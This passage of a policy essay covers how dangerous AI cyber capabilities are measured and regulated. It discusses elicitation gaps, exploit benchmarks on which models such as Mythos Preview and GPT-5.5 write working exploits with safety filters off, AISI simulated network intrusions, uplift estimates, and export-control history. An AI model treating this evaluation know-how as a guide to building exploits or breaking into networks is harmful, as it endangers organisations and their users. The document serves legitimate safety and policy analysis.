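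In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated the size of such gains. They studied ways to improve a finished model, including better prompts, tools, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on selected data. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have brought the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. These figures come from particular benchmarks and can't simply be multiplied together, but they show that people who can't afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one.

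Scaffolds alone can make a large difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a result from the 2025 study that forecast agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested, and still treats its results as lower bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's abilities leaves out the test set-up, it is really a claim about the set-up.

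Even the choice of targets can hide a skill. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a test in which models received 50 groups of crashes from the Firefox browser and had to turn one into an exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better when the researchers removed the two underlying flaws that were much easier to exploit than the rest. From a few transcripts, they guessed that it had been recognising those two as the best flaws, then using up its effort in failed attempts to exploit them. Without them, it looked further and found flaws it could use.

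Safeguards are another cause of low scores. In one experiment, researchers tried to get OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write exploits with the company's ordinary safety filters on. The filters stopped 88 percent of the runs before the model used any tools, and none of the other runs succeeded. With the filters off, the same model wrote more than a hundred exploits. Testing with the filters on can fairly measure how well they work, but it shows very little about what a thief with a copy of the weights could do.

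### How much computing time to allow

Testers usually stop a model once the tokens it has read and written reach a set limit. For a long time the limit hardly mattered, because models got lost in long tasks and wasted any extra tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this had changed with models released from November 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, shows that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which an attacker could easily afford.

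The effect varies widely between kinds of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
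| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in the table have different implications. On HealthBench, the budget grew about 600-fold and the scores barely changed, so computing time was not limiting the models. On the two programming benchmarks, the usual budget was already large, and McFadyen and colleagues at most doubled it. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

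AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why token budgets matter so much in computer security. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit, and help little when it gets no feedback. An agent also needs more tokens for longer tasks: thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones people worry about.

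AISI measures this with a time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the leading models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Before Mythos Preview, AISI had estimated that the horizon at the lower limit doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would take about 13 months to rise from 2 hours to 14. Officials who waited for it to reach 14 hours before acting would therefore act about a year after anyone willing to pay for more tokens could have had the same performance.

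AISI keeps the token limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones. But new models gain more from extra tokens, so the low limit puts them at a slight disadvantage. For models released over the past year, progress looks about 60 percent faster when AISI measures it with the larger budget.

### When the test is too easy

A perfect score also gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because testers cannot tell how much harder a problem the model could have solved. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models.

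AISI had the same problem with its private tasks. The longest would take an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the low token limit. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon, so it needs the limit to keep the tasks hard enough, even though the limit makes its scores too low.

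Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because of the model's skill at writing exploits. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure that skill, so Anthropic had to test the model on real software and see what flaws it found. This was probably more accurate than a benchmark would have been, but outsiders could not repeat the test, and most of the flaws were still secret because nobody had fixed them yet.

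### Two rounds at the AI Security Institute

AISI tested Mythos Preview twice on its simulated networks and described the first round in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial plant. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to the industrial equipment, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment. Mythos Preview's scores were still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

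Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six in ten attempts could easily be due to chance. The Cooling Tower result is harder to explain that way. If AISI also made ten attempts in the first round, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would have failed all ten only about 3 percent of the time. So the newer checkpoint probably was better. AISI notes that ability can jump without a new model release. Officials who had filed the first result under "Mythos Preview" would have had outdated information, even though the product's name had not changed.

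### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

In May 2026 two academic teams, with help from the AI companies, published the harder tests that had been missing. In both tests, a model receives a known vulnerability and has to write a working exploit for it.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested AI models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, with all of V8's normal defences on. It split the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, and checked each step automatically. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each, and the best result counted. Mythos Preview reached the final step on 18 of the 41 flaws, while none of the eight publicly available models reached it in the same set-up.

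*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system. It allowed one two-hour attempt at each flaw with the main defences off, and later repeated the successful cases with defences on.

| Model | ExploitGym, intended flaw | ExploitGym, any flaw | ExploitGym, defences on | ExploitBench, full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 | 18 |
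| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns differ because models sometimes broke in through a flaw other than the one they had been given. Wang and colleagues did not count these cases as successes because they wanted to compare models on the same flaws. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an attacker does not care which flaw they use, so the larger count better reflects what the models can do.

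The test also missed some of the ability because it stopped after two hours. When Wang and colleagues let two models continue for six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still producing more well after the two-hour mark. Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6 partly because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and gave up.

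A tester with only one of these benchmarks could easily have misjudged GPT-5.5. It looks close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym with defences off, but is far behind on ExploitBench. The defences probably explain much of this difference. When Wang and colleagues turned them on in ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 kept only 3 of its 27 V8 exploits, while Mythos Preview kept 17 of 38.

### How far better testing closes the gap

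Testers can address much of this with more effort. They can raise the budget until the score stops rising, try several scaffolds, turn off the filters and write harder tasks. They can then add a safety margin by assuming the model is somewhat more capable than their best result shows. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict results at larger budgets from runs at smaller ones.

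This can narrow the gap a great deal when the task is well defined and a program can check the answer. Opus 4.6's results stayed flat between 30 minutes and six hours, which is good evidence that more time alone would not have helped it. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley also tried coaching the models with reminders during the task. With coaching, Mythos Preview reached the top on 16 flaws instead of 18, but the two sets differed, and Cheng and colleagues put the combined total at 21. The best single set-up therefore missed 3 of the 21, a modest gap. GPT-5.5 gained one full exploit when it used OpenAI's own coding tool, far less than the difference between the two models.

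That result seems to conflict with METR's 2024 finding, which *Frontier Lag* cites, that on some tasks elicitation matters much more than which version of a model is used. Both can be true because the effect of elicitation depends on the task and the model, so testers cannot measure it once and apply the figure to every case. More help can also make results worse. On ExploitBench, coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached the middle of the benchmark's ladder from 13 to 22, but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8. Testers therefore have to try several set-ups and keep the best result for each task, which can be expensive. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost about $204 each, so testing a single set-up with three runs for each flaw, or 123 in total, costs about $25,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but it is too much for many outside researchers.

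The obvious way to set a safety margin is to use the size of past gaps, such as AISI's sevenfold difference in time horizon or the five- to twentyfold gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated. Margins that large would probably cover ordinary improvements in prompts, tools and budgets, but they would also cause more false alarms, because some models will never improve that much. They don't help when a model has a perfect score, because there is no measured limit to add them to. They may also be too small for a technique as new as step-by-step prompting was.

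A developer who hosts the model can test it again when someone invents a better technique. If they release the weights, the margin has to cover everything anyone will ever work out how to do with them.

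## Why danger cannot be read from the software alone

Even perfect testing would show only what a program can do. Whether that is dangerous also depends on who has the program, what they could use instead, and how well protected their targets are. An exploit stops being dangerous once everyone has fixed the flaw it uses, even though the exploit itself hasn't changed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue similarly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system's effects depend on its users, permissions and safeguards as well as its abilities.

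### The factors of added harm

For a decision about sequestering, the harm that matters is the harm a release would add to what would happen anyway. A rough formula for one year is

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D − B

N is the number of attempts by people who would misuse the capability. p₀ is their chance of success with their existing tools, and p₁ is their chance with the new one. The difference, p₁ − p₀, is the uplift. D is the average damage from a successful attempt, and B is the harm that defenders prevent by using the same capability. If the result is negative, the release makes people safer overall.

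Testers can estimate p₁, but only for the users and targets they include in the test. N depends on how many people want to do harm, p₀ on rival tools, D on what the victims stand to lose, and B on whether defenders act.

The formula also treats N as fixed, but a cheap or easy tool can bring in people who would not have tried before. And it uses average damage, which works well enough for break-ins but badly for something like a pandemic, where D is so large that even a tiny uplift could decide the result. Nobody has a good estimate of D or the uplift for a pandemic.

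### The same tool with better defences

Suppose a developer has a tool that finds flaws in web servers and writes exploits for them. Attackers already make 10,000 attempts a year on such servers. Two percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. If the developer publishes the tool, attackers succeed 5 percent of the time against organisations that do nothing. Organisations that run the tool on their own servers and fix the flaws it finds cut that rate to 1 percent. Attackers cannot tell which organisations have done this, so they spread their attempts evenly across all of them.

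| Organisations that make repairs | Extra break-ins at the others | Break-ins prevented by repairs | Net effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 50 | $10 million more damage |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | no change |
| 90% | 30 | 90 | $6 million less damage |

The tool, the attackers and the cost of a break-in are the same in every row. Publishing does harm if fewer than three quarters of organisations make repairs and good if more do, and no one could learn that share by testing the tool.

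The result also holds only if attackers choose targets at random. If they can scan for unrepaired servers and aim all 10,000 attempts at those, 5 percent will succeed, causing 500 break-ins instead of the original 200. Publishing then does harm even if 90 percent of organisations have made repairs. Real attackers do scan, so an estimate based on average defences is probably too optimistic.

### Why repair and attack share a skill

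Defenders and attackers do mostly the same work on software flaws, so it is hard for a developer to release the part of a capability that helps defenders and keep back the rest. Like the hypothetical code-repair program, a person repairing a flaw has to find the mistake and an input that triggers it. An attacker has to find both too, but then writes an exploit instead of a correction. Even the correction helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see where the flaw was, then attack people who have not updated.

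Developers can filter exploit code out of the training data, but a model that understands why programs fail would still have most of what it needs to write exploits. However, a model can become good at finding and fixing flaws before it becomes good at exploiting them. This was true of Claude Opus 4.6, so early in 2026 a developer could release a model with much of the benefit and little of the danger, but the next model was good at exploiting flaws as well.

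A shared skill need not help attackers and defenders equally. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that AI helps attackers more for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the argument, which starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker's agent can detect at once whether an exploit worked, and little is lost if it failed. Defenders often have no clear sign of success. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it.

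This argument is convincing when applied to people defending a running network. It applies much less to programmers checking their own code before they ship it, because they can see whether the crash has gone away and nobody depends on the software yet. The history of an older bug-finding tool suggests that this difference can matter a lot.

### How fuzzers changed sides

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program many random or slightly damaged inputs and records which ones make it crash. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had the idea in the late 1980s, when storm noise on a telephone line kept crashing the programs he was using remotely. In a 1990 study, he and his colleagues used random input to crash between a quarter and a third of the standard utility programs on every version of Unix they tested.

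A crash is often the first sign of a vulnerability, so an attacker can use a fuzzer without changing it. Carlini and colleagues recall in their assessment of Mythos Preview that when people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, there was concern that attackers would find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing also became a routine part of defence. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which began in 2016, runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software, and by 2023 it had helped programmers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

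Fuzzers came to help defenders more than attackers because programmers could run them first. Attackers cannot use flaws that programmers fix before release, and an attacker who later runs the same fuzzer finds the easy crashes gone. This advantage depended on cheap computing and on people who acted on the results. For an old router whose maker no longer issues fixes, a fuzzer still mainly helps attackers.

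AI models may well end up favoring defenders, as some people expect because fuzzers did, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Fuzzers took decades to become routine, and a person still has to do the hard work of turning a crash into an exploit. Software that has already been fuzzed can also contain flaws that a better tool would find. *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, published by The Decoder, reports from Anthropic's figures that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting a problem.

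### A misuse that nobody had thought of

People saw the harmful use of fuzzers early, but Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for new medicines, did not see how its software could be misused until the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited it to speak on the subject in 2021. Its researchers had spent decades on this kind of work, but "the thought had never previously struck us", Fabio Urbina and colleagues wrote in a 2022 paper. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a summary from King's College London, a co-author's university, describes how they prepared for the talk by making the software favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The researchers did not make any of them.

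The researchers knew the software could judge toxicity and relied on this every day to keep harmful molecules out of their results, but they had never asked what else the ability was good for. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of the conference, reports that the invitation itself often encourages speakers to consider how someone could misuse their work. That is mildly reassuring, since asking the question takes little effort and the answer came quickly. But somebody has to ask, and the people who know a tool best may be so used to its purpose that they don't.

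The experiment is weaker evidence of how dangerous the software was. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, points out that it showed how easily people could redirect such a tool, not that the proposed molecules were really toxic. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI's help. This is a good objection about uplift, because a person who wants a poison can choose a known one, and still has to make it. But a new agent could still matter, because safeguards that rely on lists of known agents might miss it. Urbina and colleagues also worried about commercial laboratories that make molecules to order, which they considered poorly regulated. If they are right, the danger of the drug-discovery software depends partly on checks at companies that its developers do not control.

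### GPT-2 and the harm that did not come

OpenAI made the opposite prediction about GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake news. Some researchers thought this was a sensible precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported that people found the model's text convincing, and that outside researchers had shown how to retrain the model to write extremist propaganda.

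So OpenAI was right about what the model could do but wrong, or at least too early, about the harm. The Decoder suggests that the harm did not appear partly because alternatives were already available. It quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who said in 2019 that a staged release was not very useful for work that others could easily replicate. But people could have misused the alternatives too, so replication explains why withholding GPT-2 would have prevented little harm, not why so little harm occurred. A likelier reason is that propagandists could already write, or hire people who could, and GPT-2 did not help with the harder task of finding an audience.

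The evidence that GPT-2 did no harm is also fairly weak. When machine-written text works as intended, readers don't realize a machine wrote it, so OpenAI could easily have overlooked some misuse. Nine months is a short time to look. And the finding applies to a model that wrote passable text in 2019, not to the much better ones that followed. Still, the evidence does seem strong enough to call the original alarm exaggerated.

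### A trial with 153 novices

Neither case measured uplift directly, which requires giving the tool to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this in a laboratory. AI models had been outperforming experts on written biology tests, and the researchers wanted to know whether access to such models would help beginners do the work by hand.

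Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor and no written procedure, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The people who graded their samples did not know who had used AI.

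The main measure, which the researchers had registered beforehand, was how many people completed all three of the core tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Researchers' own assumption in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
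| Same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did no better on the main measure. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they had also overestimated how well people would do without it. Growing cells was the one task with a clear sign of benefit. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance for the whole group but reached it among regular attenders, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI users also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

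AI may still have helped, because so few people finished the core tasks that chance could hide a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. Its best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This fits a modest benefit or none, but makes a very large one unlikely.

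Some of the difficulty lay with the users. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, and participants who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because much laboratory work is easier to copy from a video than to learn by reading. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

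The trial provides little evidence about anyone other than beginners. Trained biologists might get more uplift from the same models, because they could ask better questions and spot wrong answers, or less, because they need less help. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and it tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Still, the trial is much better evidence about uplift than a written test, and it shows that experts can overestimate uplift even when they know the models' scores.

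### Old attacks at a lower price

In computer security, the argument over uplift became public in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. Some analysts called this marketing, as others had with GPT-2. AISLE, an AI security firm, raised a better objection. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports AISLE's finding that free, downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. If attackers already have tools that are nearly as good, p₀ is close to p₁, and withholding the new model achieves little.

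AISLE had made the task much easier, though, by giving the models only the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines and verifying that they led to real exploits. An attacker could cut a large program into pieces and give each one to a small model, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose 5 pieces out of 10,000 contain a flaw, and a model recognises all 5 but also wrongly flags a tenth of the sound pieces. It would get a perfect score if tested only on the faulty pieces, but on the whole program it would produce about 1,000 false reports along with the 5 real ones, and a skilled person would have to sort them.

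*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, warns that models that catch nearly every real flaw tend to report plausible but nonexistent flaws in correct code. It also criticizes Anthropic for not publishing how often Mythos Preview did this, which makes it hard to judge how far ahead the model was.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, accepted that smaller models might match Mythos Preview, but said that using them this way would take more technical skill, careful prompting and better tools. This undermines the sceptics' conclusion without disputing their main fact. If a new model lets unskilled people do what only skilled people could do before, the best attackers gain little, but there are many more attackers. Experts in a particular field may also gain. Schneier on Security predicts that Mythos Preview will be weakest on unusual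 software, such as the programs inside medical devices, but suggests that an attacker who knows that field could supply what the model lacks.

Lower cost can raise the risk even if nobody's chance of success changes. Suppose an attempt takes $2,000 worth of a skilled attacker's time and succeeds 2 percent of the time, and a success brings in $50,000. The average return is $1,000, so the attacker would lose money on average. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $100 with the same chance of success, each attempt makes an average profit of $900. The number of targets worth attacking, N, then rises from almost zero to as many as the attacker can find.

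The pattern the NCSC reported on November 24, 2026 looks similar. Since September, the agency had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software designed for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. But the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might not be.

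This partly supports both sides. Attackers could already do a good deal of damage with existing tools, which they would keep even if a leading model were withheld, as the sceptics said, but their opponents were right that old techniques become more dangerous when they take little effort. The agency's public account did not give the number of attacks, and some of the rise may come from attackers who would have struck anyway and changed tools. That seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, given how much the agents reduce the effort an attack takes.

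The NCSC had earlier predicted, roughly correctly, that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. An increase in a familiar harm was probably easier to foresee than a new kind of harm. The timing of the increase was harder to predict. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on November 3, three weeks before the agency announced the rise, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in flaws that AI was helping to uncover. Meanwhile, the programmers who maintain the core of Linux had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

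The sceptics' case also depends on the leading models staying close to the tools everyone has. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test in which they were far apart. The test used a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in the same year, never did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168 per success.

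The simulated network had no security staff to notice an intruder, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC therefore cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought the newest models could perhaps, or even probably, break into some British company networks, especially those that did not meet basic security standards.

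The agency also expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. Once they do, withholding a model like GPT-6.2 Astra will deny attackers much less, even though the model will be as capable as it is now and attackers will be more dangerous. The NCSC has told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

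## Writing the list of dangerous capabilities in advance

How dangerous a program is depends partly on who has it and whom they attack, but a law cannot forbid whatever turns out to be dangerous, because people need to know beforehand whether it applies to them. Whoever writes the law therefore has to choose an observable feature of the software as the trigger and hope that it picks out the dangerous cases. The United States tried this with encryption long before anyone tried it with AI.

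### Encryption code as a munition

In 1954 the US government put cryptography on its list of munitions, along with tanks and explosives, so anyone exporting it needed permission. The rule covered any product that kept messages secret, regardless of who made it or for what purpose.

Daniel Bernstein ran into this rule as a doctoral student at Berkeley, after writing an encryption program called Snuffle. He had described the method in an academic paper, in source code (human-readable program text) and in English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that all three required one. According to the federal appeals court opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), it was only in June 1995, after Bernstein had sued, that the department conceded the paper was not restricted.

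Snuffle also exposed a gap in the list. The export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which a student could use to build an encryption program. A one-way hash function turns any input into a short, scrambled output from which nobody can practically recover the input. Programmers use such functions to check that a file hasn't changed. Bernstein believed that anyone could easily turn one into an encryption program, and wrote Snuffle to prove it. One way is to feed a secret key and the scrambled text sent so far into the hash function, then use the output to scramble the next character. A recipient with the same key can compute the same output and undo the scrambling.

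In 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, but the rules stayed strict. Posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could read counted as exporting it. The department exempted most software that was already public or that foreigners could get elsewhere, but it did not exempt encryption. A programmer might therefore have needed a licence to post code that a foreign spy could already download from another country. The rules exempted code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

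The appeals court objected mainly to how officials decided whether to grant export licences. They could refuse one whenever they thought the export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the decision. The judges held that this gave officials "boundless discretion" to censor scientific writing before publication. The rules were probably left vague because officials could not say in advance which encryption programs would do harm and wanted to keep the power to judge each one individually.

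According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules for open-source encryption before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 a judge found that he had no standing to sue. A lower court's 1997 decision in his favour is still the leading American case on encryption and free speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

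The officials correctly told the court that encryption could hide the communications of terrorists and drug smugglers. Their list failed because its trigger stayed the same while the use of encryption spread. When they first wrote the entry, few people outside governments and armies needed encryption, so restricting it did little harm. By the 1990s, banks and internet shops depended on it.

### "Intrusion software"

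The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on common export lists for arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its 41 members added an entry for "intrusion software". People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they wanted to curb surveillance products such as FinFisher, whose parent company marketed it to secret police, and not the exploits that security researchers use.

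But the drafters defined the software by its technical features rather than its customers. Their definition, which the US government reprinted in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2015), has two parts. The software must avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or alter data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that outside instructions can run.

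A researcher's proof that a web browser has a serious flaw often meets both parts of the definition. Browsers run web pages inside a sandbox, which keeps a page's code away from the rest of the computer, and the definition lists sandboxing as a countermeasure. To show how serious the flaw is, the researcher writes an exploit that escapes the sandbox and runs the researcher's own code. The exploit is the same whether the researcher sends it to the browser's maker or to a secret police force.

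The drafters had anticipated this, so they controlled the products that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. A researcher could therefore send an exploit abroad without a licence but might need one for the tool that produced it. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) explained in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* why this didn't solve the problem. Researchers make progress largely by automating their work, so they most need to exchange tools and recipes for finding flaws and generating exploits.

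Bratus and colleagues also argued that the definition covered ordinary software. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts a running program and sends it to different code, and programmers use it to patch security flaws and look for bugs. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path. These examples are weaker than the researcher's exploit, because the definition also requires that the software be designed to avoid detection or defeat a countermeasure. A lawyer could argue that Detours is not designed to do either, but a small company without an export lawyer would have had to guess whether the definition covered its software.

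The Commerce Department's 2015 draft confirmed part of the critics' argument. The department wrote that the controls would cover penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. It proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and would normally refuse one for anything that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. Someone who found such a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to explain to that company how an attacker could exploit it.

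The department received almost 300 comments. Many people wrote that the entry was too broad, that it would burden legitimate business and that it could cripple security research. The department decided that it could not fix the problem by amending its own draft, so the United States renegotiated the text at Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017. Under the rule that followed, *Information Security Controls* (Federal Register, 2021), the entry no longer covers technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, or products that only deliver ordinary updates. It also refers more narrowly to "command and control" of intrusion software.

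The 2021 rule added an American exemption that lets exporters send most of these items to most countries without a licence. The exemption does not cover exports to many foreign governments, or exports by anyone who has reason to know that somebody will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's permission. So whether an export needs a licence now depends heavily on who receives the software and what they want it for.

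This is close to what Bratus (2015) had said would be necessary in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. Export officials like to define a technology by its technical features so that they don't have to judge anyone's intentions, but Bratus argued that this fails for software. The 2014 paper had proposed a better technical definition, which would have covered software that secretly sends a person's data out of a device. That definition is closer to the harm, since surveillance is useless if the data never reaches the people watching. But it depended on whether the user had given "informed permission", which nobody can tell from the code. It would also have missed software that wrecks a computer without copying anything.

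Wassenaar took four years to correct the entry, and the American rule took effect only on March 7, 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*.

The controls have still done some good. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) credits them with creating records of who sells these tools to whom, and with allowing governments to block sales and prosecute companies that evade the rules. The paper identifies 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware or similar tools. About 60 of them are outside the 43 states that have promised to use export controls against abusive sales; the other 68 percent are inside. Export controls also do little about a government that misuses spyware at home. Lawfare notes that several EU states reportedly used products from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, without triggering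 any export controls.

The American rule does not apply to published software, so a company may need a licence to sell an attack tool that a hobbyist can legally publish for free. The rule would probably also miss a general AI model that writes exploits, because it covers software "specially designed" for the purpose, and Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to write them. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the US government restricted two later Anthropic models in June 2026 through a letter to the company, having rescinded a planned list entry for model weights a year earlier.

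### Restricting a whole subject

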